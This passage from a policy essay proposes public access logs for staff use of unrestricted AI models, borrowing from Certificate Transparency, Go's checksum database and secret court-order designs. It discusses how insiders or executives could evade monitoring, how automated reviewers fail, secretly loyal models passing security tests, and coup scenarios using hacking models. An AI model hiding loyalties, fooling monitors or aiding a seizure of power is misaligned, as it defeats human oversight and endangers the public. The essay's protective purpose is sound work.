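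| Board | Which projects and exceptions it approved | Approval number, the user's rank and whether anyone switched monitoring off |
| Regulator | What the developer has declared, and what other developers do | Model, missing safeguards, type of role and type of project |
| Journalists | Public statements and what their sources tell them | Daily totals by model and type of use |
| Rival developers | How much access such work normally takes | Delayed totals by type of work |
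| Automated reviewer | The conversation and any records it receives | Project, permitted uses and a hash that matches the conversation |

The person named in the entry can detect a borrowed login, much as a Sigstore user can detect a signature they never made. The developer could let employees search a public log without identifying them to everyone else by using a technique from Valsorda's directory of encryption keys. An ordinary hash would not protect a four-digit staff number from guessing, so the developer would use a verifiable random function, as Valsorda does. It works like a hash that only the holder of a private key can compute, but anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The developer would give employee 0417 the code that the function produces for that number, with a proof that it is correct, and the employee would search the log for that code. The gate would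 have to check the code before each session, because otherwise the developer could log the session under a different code.

People who check the log for entries in their own name would catch only impersonation. If a session was improper, the person named in the entry is the likely culprit, unlike a domain owner, who is the likely victim of a forged certificate.

Supervisors come closest to having the domain owner's list of ordered certificates, since they know that 0417 was assigned to project 212 and not to attack planning. They already see confidential work, so the entries they check can be detailed. However, they are poor judges of sessions they requested or took part in, and only the board supervises the chief executive.

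The closest equivalent to a domain owner is a customer whose data staff have opened, because the customer knows whether it asked for help. But most sessions with an unreleased model involve no customer.

Directors can compare entries with the exceptions they approved. If the board has never allowed anyone to use model A without monitoring, directors can question a single unmonitored session without reading the conversation. But they meet only occasionally and usually get their information from the managers they are supposed to supervise. Entries for senior executives should therefore go directly to a named independent director.

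A regulator can look for contradictions between the log and what the developer has declared. In June 2026, when the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, officials could have used such a log to check that no excluded person used them afterward. The entries would have needed to show the model and whether the user was permitted to use it, but not the prompts. A regulator who oversees several developers would also notice if one company's executives used unrestricted models far more than executives at other companies. In doubtful cases, the regulator needs the power to see the project file and the conversation.

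Journalists could rarely judge a single entry, but they could compare totals with public statements. If a developer announced that it had stopped using a model and the log showed 400 sessions the next day, they could see the contradiction without any confidential details. The Fina case is a good argument for letting outsiders look, since the people who raised the alarm neither owned the address nor worked for the certificate authority.

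Rival developers know what normal testing looks like and would read the log more eagerly than anyone else. But they would also have reason to exaggerate what they found and to search the log for commercial secrets. It would be safer to have them tell the regulator how many sessions normal testing takes than to let them read individual entries.

Only an automated reviewer, probably an AI model, could read every conversation in full. It could run inside the developer's systems, so the text would never leave them. But if the developer chooses and configures the reviewer, management could have it ignore certain people, and a secretly loyal model might do so without instructions. An outside auditor should therefore choose the version and check its hash. The reviewer also needs the list of approved projects to tell a permitted test from an attack.

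### A hundred false alarms for one real case

Automated review has a further problem because illegitimate sessions are rare. Suppose staff hold 10,000 sessions and one is illegitimate. The reviewer flags 99 per cent of illegitimate sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate ones:

```
expected true alarms    = 1 × 0.99      ≈ 1
expected false alarms   = 9,999 × 0.01  ≈ 100
chance an alarm is real = 0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 1%
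```

A reviewer that is right 99 per cent of the time therefore produces about 100 false alarms for every true one. At a thousand sessions a day, an investigator would receive about ten alarms a day and find about one real case every ten days. Spending an hour on each alarm would be more than a full-time job. The investigator would also come to expect an innocent explanation, and might accept 0417's story about a routine test. Noise was also why Cloudflare had not switched on alerts for all its domains.

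Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than raising the hit rate, which is already close to its maximum:

| Method | False alarms | Chance of flagging the illegitimate session | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 1% false-alarm rate | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| One reviewer, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 10 | 99% | 9% |
| Two independent reviewers, 1% each, both must flag | 1 | 98% | 50% |

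The last row is optimistic, because two AI models may well flag the same harmless sessions and miss the same illegitimate ones when the user gives a cover story. A second reviewer would then add little.

A domain owner largely avoids this problem by comparing certificates with a list of orders instead of judging how suspicious they look. Approvals could serve as a similar list if each one named the people, models and dates it covered, and every log entry carried the number of an approved project. A simple program could then flag every session that does not match an approval, and most false alarms would come from clerical errors that the developer can correct. The AI reviewer would still have to look for misuse within approved projects, such as 0417's use of a real test as cover, but not for unapproved sessions.

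The 99 per cent hit rate is also an assumption, and an insider who knows how the reviewer works will try to lower it. An auditor could measure the rate by staging illegitimate sessions and counting how many the reviewers report. Treitz and Künnemann argue that monitors should be accountable too. Requiring reviewers to sign a verdict on every entry would help, because the auditor could then tell a test they had misjudged from one that nobody had read. The auditor should log a sealed list of the tests beforehand, because an employee caught in a real case might otherwise claim it was a test.

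## When the developer, the log operator and the suspect are the same

An AI developer that sets up an access log will probably run it on its own machines, because its staff already produce the records. The developer then writes the entries, holds the signing key and employs the people the entries describe. Certificate logs avoid this by dividing the work among several organisations, though some do more than one job.

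### Who does what on the web

Certificate authorities issue certificates, log operators publish them, browser makers decide which authorities and logs their browsers accept, and domain owners watch for certificates they did not order. DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt are authorities that also run logs. In *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, Let's Encrypt invites every other publicly trusted authority to use its logs. Google has all four roles, since it runs an authority, several logs and the Chrome browser, and owns some of the domains that attackers most want to imitate.

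A company with all these roles could issue a false certificate, sign a false promise to log it and have its own browser accept the result. Chrome makes this harder by requiring timestamps from two different operators. Google counts operators as different if they have separate entries in its published list of logs. If a log changes operator, Chrome attributes each timestamp to whoever ran the log on the day the timestamp was issued. Chrome relies largely on the operators' word that they are independent. Under its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, an applicant asserts that it is organisationally independent of all existing operators, and must report any change. Chrome may remove a log at any time for any reason, so it doesn't have to prove that an operator lied before removing its log.

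Google used to have a larger role. There were few log operators in the early years, and *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) explains that several of them could have colluded to hide a certificate. Submitting test certificates would not have exposed them, because they could have published the tests and hidden only the forged certificate. Chrome therefore required every certificate to have one timestamp from a Google log. It dropped the rule for certificates issued on or after 15 April 2022, after starting the spot checks on timestamps described earlier.

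The old pattern has continued since the rule ended. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) found that Let's Encrypt appeared to be the only authority spreading its certificates evenly over the accepted logs. Two large authorities, DigiCert and Sectigo, each used their own logs and Google's, so Google is usually the only outside operator that has promised to log their certificates. An engineer at Google's certificate authority replied that its submission software still needed updating to reflect the end of the rule.

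### A missed deadline, a flipped bit and an exposed key

Log operators have broken the rules many times, and the discussions that followed are public. On 16 October 2016 a Google log called Aviator took up to 26.2 hours to add new certificates, longer than the 24 hours Google had promised. Google's automatic monitoring detected the delay. Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, reported five days later that a few busy clients had submitted certificates faster than the log could process them, and that the protection against flooding had not started when it should have. Google's engineers had also closed the log to some submissions for nearly five hours, without announcing it, while they worked through the backlog.

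Google's Chrome team then had to judge one of Google's own logs. A separate team ran the log, but outsiders could not easily see this. Ryan Sleevi of Chrome calculated that the delay could have hidden a bad certificate for only 2.2 hours longer than the rules allowed. He still saw a case for removing Aviator, to avoid any suggestion that Google treated its own logs differently. Ben Laurie, who had helped invent the system, objected that a log flooded with valid certificates must either fall behind or turn some away, and that both broke the policy. Sleevi disagreed, because the policy required only 99 per cent availability and so allowed a log to turn some away. Most other commenters wanted leniency, partly because a harsh penalty might discourage organisations from running logs.

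On 14 November, Sleevi (2016) ruled in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* that one missed deadline did not justify disqualification, noting that other companies' logs had survived single incidents. But some people would still see favouritism, so Google's log team agreed to stop accepting certificates into Aviator. Its existing timestamps remained valid.

A flipped bit did more damage to DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. On 30 June 2021, the monitor run by Andrew Ayer of SSLMate computed a root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries and found that it differed from the signed root. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. He flipped the bits of that entry's correct hash one at a time and found that changing a single bit gave the hash in the tree. The likely cause was faulty hardware or a cosmic ray.

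DigiCert could not repair the log. To do so, it would have had to find an entry that produced the wrong hash, which nobody knows how to do, or sign a second root for a tree size it had already signed. It made the log read-only, and no website stopped working. DigiCert lost the log even though the one-bit difference suggested an accident. A substituted certificate would have had a completely different hash.

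In the third case, on 2 May 2020, an attacker exploited a flaw in the software that DigiCert used to manage the servers of its CT2 log, and could have fetched the log's signing key. DigiCert discovered the break-in itself the next day. *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) reports that the attacker ran other programs on the servers and seemed unaware that they could get the key. DigiCert could not prove that the attacker had not taken the key, so it assumed the key was stolen. Rowley proposed distrusting every timestamp issued after the last tree head known to predate the attack.

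Chrome retired the log, but *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) set the cut-off at the moment the log became read-only, nearly a day after the attack. An earlier cut-off would have been unfair to sites that had obtained certificates in between and would not have protected anyone, because every certificate also needed a timestamp from a log that Chrome still accepted. O'Brien added that Chrome cannot distinguish accidents from intentional misbehaviour and so treats nearly all incidents as intentional, which is stricter than Sleevi's approach to Aviator. Chrome has since published some guidance on how it weighs an incident's severity, announced in *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* (DeBlasio, 2025).

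Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 ended the log's life:

| Failure | Cases | Ended the log |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate promised but never added | 6 | 6 |
| Deadline for adding certificates missed | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Inconsistent tree heads | 4 | 4 |
| Data lost | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
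| Signing key exposed | 1 | 1 |

He attributed none of the 23 cases to a dishonest operator, although four causes remain unknown. Most were ordinary engineering faults, and he estimates that better log software would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23. The main improvement would be to withhold the receipt until the operator has signed and stored a new tree head.

The inconsistent tree heads are the most awkward precedent for an access log. In 2016 an operator reused a log's key for a test log, and in 2020 another operator connected a test log to the production logs' database. An AI developer caught with two signed versions of its log could also blame a mistake with a test log, and that might be true. The rules should therefore treat inconsistent tree heads as a violation whatever the cause, as Chrome does.

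Investigating such a case would also require closer scrutiny of individuals than is customary on the web. After the CT2 break-in, one participant asked whether the people who had designed and approved the exposed system, including managers, had worked on other systems. Sleevi and others objected that a review should look for faults in systems without blaming individuals. That custom encourages operators to report their own mistakes, as DigiCert did. But if the operator's managers are the suspects, investigators have to ask who made each decision.

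### One company in every role

Suppose that staff member 0388 copied the weights of model A on 14 September because the chief executive asked for a private copy. The developer runs the log, and independent witnesses cosign its tree heads. The chief executive can still order the log's staff to do any of the following:

| Order | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Leave the copying out of the log | Nothing, unless some other record shows it |
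| Log it weeks later | When the entry first appeared, but not when the copying happened |
| Record it as an ordinary session | A valid entry |
| Stop the log | No new tree heads, and no reliable explanation |
| Replace the signing key | An abandoned log and a new one, perhaps with a story about a break-in |
| Delete the stored entries | Roots that no longer have any entries to go with them |

Once the witnesses have signed a tree head that covers the true entry, and assuming enough of them are honest, the chief executive cannot have the entry changed or removed, insert another before it, or show the public a different list without leaving evidence. A dishonest management therefore has a strong reason to act before the entry is made. Ordering that the entry be left out is the easiest way to do this and the hardest to detect.

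Stopping the log is conspicuous, but outages are common enough that the operator could blame one. Sleevi wrote that Chrome limited downtime partly because an operator could use it to hide mistakes. Even 99 per cent availability allows almost 88 hours offline a year, far more than an insider would need to use an unrestricted model for an evening. Nobody should be able to open a session with the model while its access log is down.

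When a company replaces its log's key, the new log's first entry should contain the old log's final tree head, and witnesses should refuse to sign the new log without it. The company could then change keys after a real break-in without discarding its history. Outsiders should keep watching the old log too, because its key still works. In a January 2022 message in *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, Ayer reported that the log had come back online for about two hours and published a larger tree.

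### Go's log and the company that runs it

A log can bind the party that runs it, as the Go programming language shows. Go programmers build software from shared packages called modules, and Google runs a server that fetches modules from their authors' sites. The authors do not sign their modules, so without a record nobody could later prove what a site had served. Google therefore records each module's name, version and hash in the Go checksum database, a transparency log that it also runs. Valsorda points out that no separate organisation produces the entries.

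Suppose Google, or an intruder there, wants to give one programmer a doctored module. The programmer's copy of the go command, which installs modules, checks an inclusion proof for the module's hash and rejects the module if the proof is missing. To pass this check, Google or the intruder has to log the doctored hash, where the module's author can see that it does not match the real code. Independent services such as Source Spotter read the log and email authors about new entries. Valsorda describes the operator as staking its reputation to give other people time to check.

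A log of software modules works if the programmer's computer rejects any module without proof that it was logged, everyone sees the same log, and someone who can recognise a bad entry eventually reads it. With an AI developer's log, witnesses can ensure that everyone sees the same version. The other two conditions fail when the developer's staff use a model internally, because no outsider's computer receives anything it could reject, and few readers could judge the entries. A log run by the developer would commit it to the entries it made but would not force it to make any.

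Google can safely run both the server and the log for Go because the check happens on someone else's machine. This also suggests that putting an AI developer's gate under outside control would achieve more than moving only its log to another company.

### Ways to divide the work

An outside operator would still help. If another organisation held the key and stored the entries, the developer's chief executive could not stop the log, replace the key or delete existing entries. The developer could still omit or misdescribe sessions, since the operator knows only what it receives. The developer would also choose and pay the operator unless the rules prevented it. Chrome's test of independence would be too weak here, because a firm that depended on the developer's contracts for its income could truthfully call itself a separate organisation.

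A single outside operator would be difficult to punish. Chrome can retire a log without breaking websites because certificates carry timestamps from other logs too. If a regulator dropped the only access log, the developer would have to stop using its restricted models or use them without a record. The regulator would therefore be under pressure to forgive almost anything the operator did.

Using several log operators solves that problem. As in the divided version of larch, the gate could require receipts from any two of three logs, so that work could continue if one log failed. Hiding an entry would then take two dishonest operators. Auditors would have to read all three logs, since an entry might appear in only one log run by an honest operator, but this would be little work at a thousand entries a day.

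Another option is to split the signing key. In threshold signing, several parties each hold a share of the key, and a set number of them can produce a signature together without assembling the whole key in one place. If the developer held one of five shares and a signature took three, it could not sign a second version of the log alone, and an intruder like the one at CT2 would get only one share, which is useless by itself. But the parties would have to check each new tree head before signing, as witnesses do. Separate cosignatures also show which parties signed, while many threshold schemes hide this. A split key therefore adds protection against theft but is a poor substitute for witnesses.

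Forward-secure signing deals with the question that DigiCert could not answer in 2020, namely which old signatures are still trustworthy after a theft. The signer changes the private key at regular intervals and destroys the old one, while the public key that everyone uses for checking stays the same. One simple version uses a new key each day, derived from a secret seed:

```
private key for day i = SHA-256(0x00 || seed i)
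seed for day i + 1    = SHA-256(0x01 || seed i)
```

Before the year begins, the operator computes 365 daily key pairs, arranges the public keys in a Merkle tree and publishes its root. It then keeps only the seed for day 1. Each night it replaces the seed with the next one and erases the old seed and private key. Every signature comes with that day's public key and an inclusion proof of at most nine hashes, or 288 bytes, so readers need to store only the root.

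A thief who takes the seed on 14 September, day 257, can compute the keys for the rest of the year. But nobody knows how to run SHA-256 backwards, so the thief cannot backdate a signature to 13 September or earlier. Investigators have to doubt only signatures dated 14 September or later.

This prevents a thief from backdating tree heads, but not the operator, who can secretly keep the first seed. It would stop a dishonest developer only if the seed were stored in a device that erased it automatically and that the developer could not open. Witnesses are a simpler defence, because a backdated tree head would lack their cosignatures from the earlier date.

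Mirrors keep the log's entries, which witnesses do not. In March 2022 Let's Encrypt was investigating wrong timestamps in its Oak 2022 log. According to its incident report, *Oak 2022*, staff compared 3,483 suspicious entries with Google's mirror, found 370 corrupted and retrieved the correct data for all of them. Anyone can check a mirror by recomputing the root, so its owner cannot falsify the copy unnoticed. Copies can also last longer than the operator. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* describes a log that closed in January 2026 but whose archive remained available as a torrent, a file that many people can store and share without a central server.

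An access log should have mirrors in several countries, because a court or ministry in one country could order every copy there destroyed. If the entries are too sensitive to send abroad unencrypted, the mirrors could hold encrypted copies, but someone outside the developer's reach must also hold the decryption key.

### A public log of secret court orders

Courts face a similar problem when they authorise surveillance. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act lets police obtain a court order requiring a technology company to hand over a person's data. Courts often seal these orders, and often forbid the company to tell the person. In 2016 US law enforcement made 27,850 such requests to Google, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget to unseal old orders, that almost nobody can appeal, and that neither Congress nor the public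 can tell how much surveillance there is. He proposed a public cover sheet for every sealed order.

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system that goes further, built around a public append-only log:

1. When a judge signs an order, the judge posts a commitment to its text and the date on which the seal expires. After that date the public can demand the document and check it against the commitment.
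2. When the agency asks a company for data, it posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order. The proof can show, for example, that both name the same email address without revealing it.
3. When the company hands over data, it posts a commitment to its response and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.

If even linking a request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the request matches one of a group of orders, such as all those from the past month.

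The courts can also publish totals without disclosing any judge's figures. For example, a judge who has issued 5 orders can split that number among three higher courts. The judge picks two numbers at random, 41 and 87, then chooses 77 so that the three add up to 205, whose last two digits are 05. Each court receives one number, which reveals nothing by itself. Each court adds up the numbers it received from all the judges, and the last two digits of the courts' combined sums give the national total, provided it is below 100. The actual design uses twelve courts and more elaborate calculations, which can also produce figures such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times. Rival AI developers could use the same method to publish their total number of sessions without safeguards while keeping each company's number secret.

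Frankle and colleagues assume that agencies and companies may cheat. They cite a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. They trust the courts to follow the procedure, except that courts may forget to unseal orders. The log's operator could be all the participants jointly, the courts of appeals or a single body such as the Supreme Court.

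No technology can force the log to match real events, so the design relies on the agency and the company each seeing what the other does. If the agency logs one request and sends a different one, the company can report it to the judge, and the agency can report a company that fails to log its response. But if the two collude, they can log nothing or log a false but consistent story. The only remedy then is for a judge to demand the log records when the data turns up as evidence in a trial.

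Inside an AI developer, that collusion has to be assumed from the start, because the same company employs both the person who wants access to the model and the people who provide it. The trial would rarely help either, since an attack plan or a political strategy seldom becomes evidence in court. To get the protection of the original design, a developer would need one outside party to approve sessions, as the judge does, and another to host the model.

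The design fits better when a government agency uses a private company's model. The agency and the company could each log every session, and auditors could look for sessions that appeared in only one log. In 2018 MIT News reported that the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges, and that Judge Smith hoped courts would adopt the idea.

### When the suspect gives the orders

A chief executive can undo many of these arrangements alone. The contract with an outside operator should therefore require the consent of independent directors, and notice to the regulator, before the developer can end it. Installing new software on the gate should require the same consent and notice. An order to leave sessions out of the log would still pass through employees, and those who refuse need someone outside the company to whom they can report it. That protection would disappear if AI systems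 replaced the staff who maintain the log.

A head of state could also have the government order an outside log operator in the same country to drop certain entries, under a gag order like those courts already impose on technology companies. Two domestic operators offer little protection, even if they are independent of the developer and each other. The gate should therefore require a receipt from at least one foreign operator, which should publish a tree head every day even when it has received no new entries.

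The government might respond by forbidding the developer to send records abroad, and it could give a plausible reason if the sessions concerned a military project. The foreign operator could not recover the missing entries, but it could show when they stopped. The government could also seize the gate and have its software rewritten to stop checking for receipts. Outsiders might then see only a log with suspiciously few entries.

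Forethought recommends that information too sensitive for the public should still go to many employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. If these people also received the daily tree heads, a leader would have to silence political opponents as well as engineers to conceal that the log had stopped. The recipients would need to agree in advance on how long a gap may last before they treat it as a violation, because a government preparing to seize power will have an explanation ready.

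## How quickly a public log leads to action

An entry in a log changes nothing until someone reads it, decides that something is wrong and acts. The delay between an event and the response to it has five parts:

```
total delay = entry + publication + reading + judgement + remedy
```

The time between an event and an effective response has five stages. Entry ends when the log's operator receives a record of the event, and publication ends when the record is in a tree that outsiders can see. Reading ends when someone who might recognise a problem looks at the record. Judgement ends when that reader is sure enough to act, and remedy ends when the action takes effect. A log can prevent harm only if the five stages together take less time than the event takes to cause irreversible damage.

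### Where the time goes for certificates

The certificate authority usually logs a precertificate before it issues the certificate, so entry causes no delay. Older logs can take 24 hours to publish an entry, while newer ones take at most one minute. DeBlasio said the one-minute limit was meant to help detect bad certificates faster, and expects most entries to appear almost immediately.

Nobody is obliged to read a log, so there is no deadline for spotting a suspicious certificate. Anyone who spots one may report it, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on, set deadlines for the response. The authority must investigate and send a preliminary report within 24 hours, and must be able to respond at any time of day or night. It must also revoke the certificate within 24 hours if someone has stolen the private key, or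 if the check that the applicant controlled the domain was unreliable. For most other problems, such as false information in the certificate, it has five days. Authorities had 24 hours for all 15 listed problems until the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) allowed more time where there was no immediate threat.

Cloudflare's timeline of the Fina case makes it possible to measure these stages for a single certificate. Fina issued one of its unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1 on 24 May 2025, and it stayed valid for 102 days:

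| What had to happen | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Someone posts publicly about a possible bad certificate | 99 days |
| A report reaches the right team at Cloudflare | 2 days 6 hours |
| Cloudflare declares an incident | 1 hour |
| Fina revokes the certificate | 18 hours |

Of the 99 days, 97 per cent passed before anyone noticed, and one attentive reader could have shortened the delay by three months. Publication took at most one day if the log met its deadline, so publishing instantly would have made almost no difference.

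Google also relies on people to supervise the logs themselves. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program that checks whether logs are available, consistent and complete, partly in near real time. Security engineers take turns handling its findings, aim to respond within 24 hours, and review open incidents weekly.

### Unread records at AI companies

AI companies' disclosures in 2026 show how long a problem can go unnoticed even when the company already has a record of it. The incidents concerned the conduct of AI models during tests, not the conduct of staff, so they do not show how quickly a company would catch an employee. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three of them. Anthropic later reported a fourth, and OpenAI, a rival developer, reported one of its own:

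| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at Anthropic | January | August | 9 September |
| Three at Anthropic | The earliest in April | 24 July | 30 July |
| One at OpenAI | 8 to 13 July | 19 July | 21 July |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, although the earliest was about three months old. The review missed the January incident, which went unnoticed for about seven months. Faster publication would not have helped, because Anthropic already had the transcripts.

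### Why the web can tolerate late detection

A forged certificate stops working on its expiry date even if nobody ever reads the log, and browser makers are making certificates expire sooner:

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Under the 47-day limit, Fina's certificate of 24 May would have expired by 10 July, seven weeks before anyone raised the alarm.

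Software makers can also act without the authority's help. Microsoft blocked the Fina certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare declared the incident, and about nine hours before Fina revoked them. Such a block protects a website's visitors as well as revocation does.

Finally, after a certificate authority's failures are discovered, the authority still exists and browser makers can still punish it. Cloudflare reported that Chrome and Mozilla would stop trusting certificates that Entrust, a long-established authority, issued after November 2024, because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. Entrust had to arrange for another authority, SSL.com, to supply its customers' certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month of its exposure. Neither company could use a bad certificate to take away the browser makers' power to stop trusting it.

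These remedies limit future harm but do not undo past harm. For example, people in Iran who had used DigiNotar's forged Google certificate to read emails still knew what those emails said after the certificate was revoked.

### What would correspond to revocation

A developer can close a user's account in seconds, but the user keeps every answer the model has given. Other remedies have to deal with what the user gained:

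| What the user gained | Possible remedy | When the remedy stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in other people's systems | Warn the owners and repair the flaws | When the user has broken in |
| A model with a secret loyalty | Retire it and every later model it helped to build | When it controls weapons |
| A plan for winning and keeping office | Expose it and give opponents equally capable models | When the user controls elections and courts |
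| Factories and robots | Seize them | When they can defeat whoever comes to seize them |
| A copy of the weights | Find and destroy every copy | When one is out of reach |

A forged certificate becomes less useful as its expiry date approaches, but power gained by using a model may grow over time, because its holder can use it against the people who could take it away. Approvals to use a model should still expire, perhaps after 30 days, but expiry limits only future sessions.

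### A fast seizure of power and a slow one

Forethought's scenarios include power grabs that could take a night and others that take months or years. In one of the fast ones, most of a country's military relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A group of high-ranking officers, including the few cleared to use the most advanced hacking models, breaks into that system and has it tell all military personnel at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. They then take over key government buildings without serious opposition.

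In a slow scenario, the US government puts one man in charge of a centralised AI project. He replaces the human researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and orders them to make every future system secretly loyal to him. Security tests do not detect the loyalty, and the military eventually deploys drones and tanks that will follow his orders.

Forethought does not give a timetable for either case, so the times below are invented. In both cases, a gate logs each session before it starts, the log publishes the entry within a minute, and readers get no automatic alerts.

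| Stage | Hacked advice system | Secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 21:40, as the session opens | Day 0 |
| Publication | 21:41 | Day 0 |
| Reading | 09:00, when the regulator's staff arrive | Day 30, at a monthly review |
| Judgement | 15:00, after they see the project file | Day 90, after auditors examine the training data and code |
| Remedy | 16:00, when they suspend the officers' access | Day 120, when the developer retires the affected models |
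| Point of no return | 05:00, when the officers hold the government buildings | Day 400, when the military has deployed the systems |
| Result | 11 hours too late | 280 days to spare |

In the fast case, the entry appeared in the log more than seven hours before the officers took the buildings, but nobody was on duty to read it. Even if someone had read it that night, suspending access might not have stopped the coup, because the officers no longer needed the model if they had finished breaking into the advice system by midnight. The regulator would then have had to warn the armed forces, whose usual source of advice was already giving them false advice.

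In the slow case, the log could take a day to publish each entry and still leave 279 days to spare. The bigger risk is that people misjudge what was logged. The work might appear in the log as ordinary training, and Forethought warns that auditors may be unable to find a loyalty inserted by a company with much better AI than theirs. Each month of delay may also add another generation of models to retire.

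The schedule could also shorten. Forethought expects AI that can do AI research to speed up further progress, perhaps greatly. If everything the project did took a quarter of the time, the military would have the systems by day 100, and a remedy on day 120 would come too late. Forethought also estimates that an advanced AI system could do a month or even a year of thinking in a day, so preparations that would take human hackers months might take it a weekend. A regulator that reads the log once a month is therefore relying on AI progress staying slow.

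The log is useful for catching a secret loyalty while it spreads through AI systems, which takes a long time, but not for catching the attack itself. Once the military depends on the affected systems, whoever they are secretly loyal to can order a coup at any moment, and that order need not pass through the developer's access controls or appear in its log.

### Waiting before access

A precertificate is a public statement of intent, but the authority can issue the certificate moments later. An access log could extend this idea by adding a wait:

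1. The user logs an intention that names the people, the model, the project and the dates.
2. The log publishes the intention and alerts its readers.
3. Readers with the power to object have a fixed period, say 24 hours, in which to log a signed objection.
4. The gate checks that the period has passed and that nobody has objected, then opens the session.

The gate should measure the wait by the times on witnesses' cosignatures. If it relied on its own clock, anyone who could reset the clock could skip the wait. Harm is preventable if:

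```
total delay < waiting period + time from access to irreversible harm
```

In the fast example, the regulator needed 18 hours and 20 minutes from entry to remedy, and the officers needed 7 hours and 20 minutes from access to success. A wait of just over 11 hours would satisfy the formula. A wait of more than 18 hours and 20 minutes would be much safer, because the regulator could refuse access before the officers received any answers. A 24-hour wait leaves 5 hours and 40 minutes to spare, unless it starts on a Friday evening and the regulator's office is closed until Monday.

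A waiting period before an intended use achieves nothing if nobody reads the logged intention. The rules could require a reader's signed approval instead of treating silence as consent, but an absent or obstructive reader could then stop legitimate work. That risk is probably worth accepting for the most dangerous uses, such as copying the weights or changing the gate's software.

Testing would be unworkable if each of a thousand daily sessions required a day's wait. The wait could instead apply once per project, and the named staff could then open sessions without delay until the approval expired. Staff member 0417 could still misuse a project after its wait had ended, so this method works better against new and unusual uses than against abuse of routine ones.

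### Automatic alerts and suspension

Automatic alerts for sessions that match no approval would save most of the time spent reading the log, but people would still have to make most of the judgements. An on-call reader who took 24 hours to respond, as Chrome's engineers may, would still have been too late for the officers' coup. The regulator would need staff at all hours who could understand an alert, obtain the project file and suspend access within minutes.

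The gate could also suspend a session automatically while someone investigates. Certificates have no equivalent. The CA/Browser Forum forbids authorities from listing a certificate as suspended, so an authority must revoke it permanently or leave it valid. Temporary suspension suits model access better, since a user whose session turns out to be legitimate can resume it. With about ten false alarms a day, each taking an hour to clear, legitimate users would lose about ten hours a day in total.

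Suspension is less effective when the reviewer has to read the conversation, because the model may already have answered by the time the reviewer recognises the problem. Holding each answer until the reviewer has checked it would help, but it would slow replies.

Someone planning a coup could steal the power to suspend access and use it to lock out the security staff who might otherwise use the same model to defend government systems. An automatic suspension should therefore end after a few hours unless a second, independent organisation confirms it.

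### Emergencies

Suppose attackers are using a newly discovered flaw to shut down hospitals, and a security team needs the version of model A without safeguards to find out which other systems are vulnerable. A 24-hour wait would give the attackers another day. The developer will want an exception for such cases, but exceptions are hard to limit to the emergencies they were meant for.

Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, reports that DigiCert had to revoke 83,267 web certificates because of an error in one of its checks of domain control. The company planned to revoke them all within the required 24 hours, until one customer went to court to stop it and others warned of damage to critical infrastructure. DigiCert then tried to identify customers with exceptional circumstances, but so many claimed to be exceptional that its staff could not review the claims in time, and it delayed the remaining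 revocations for everyone. The revocations took five days. Most of the customers who claimed to be exceptional probably did not qualify, but DigiCert had set no criteria in advance because it had not intended to allow any delay.

With an access log, someone may also create an emergency in order to use the exception. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state uses AI to carry out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Forethought also expects less scrutiny during real crises, when governments may rush AI systems into use.

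The best way to avoid delay in an emergency is to complete the waiting period beforehand. A developer could log a standing response team, naming its members and permitted tasks, and let readers object before anything urgent happens. The team could then start work immediately in an emergency, and every session would trigger an alert. For emergencies the team cannot handle, two people outside the requester's chain of command should have to approve a session lasting a few hours. Nobody who would gain new powers from declaring the emergency should be able to approve the session.

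### Deterrence by later exposure

A log that is too slow to stop an act may still discourage it. If investigators trace a break-in to an employee six weeks later, the employer can still dismiss that person and a court can still sentence them. Delay does little to weaken this deterrence as long as the evidence survives.

A coup is different, because its leader escapes punishment by winning. Let p be the chance that the coup succeeds, q the chance that a failed attempt leads to exposure and punishment, and L the size of the penalty:

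```
expected penalty = (1 − p) × q × L
```

Suppose a log raises q from 10 to 90 per cent:

| Chance of success (p) | Expected penalty without the log | Expected penalty with the log |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% of L | 72% of L |
| 90% | 1% of L | 9% of L |

The log greatly increases the risk for a plotter who will probably fail, but a plotter who is 90 per cent sure of success has little to fear with or without it. Exclusive access to very capable AI could make someone that confident. Against such a person, the log is more useful if it lowers the chance of success by exposing the preparations early.

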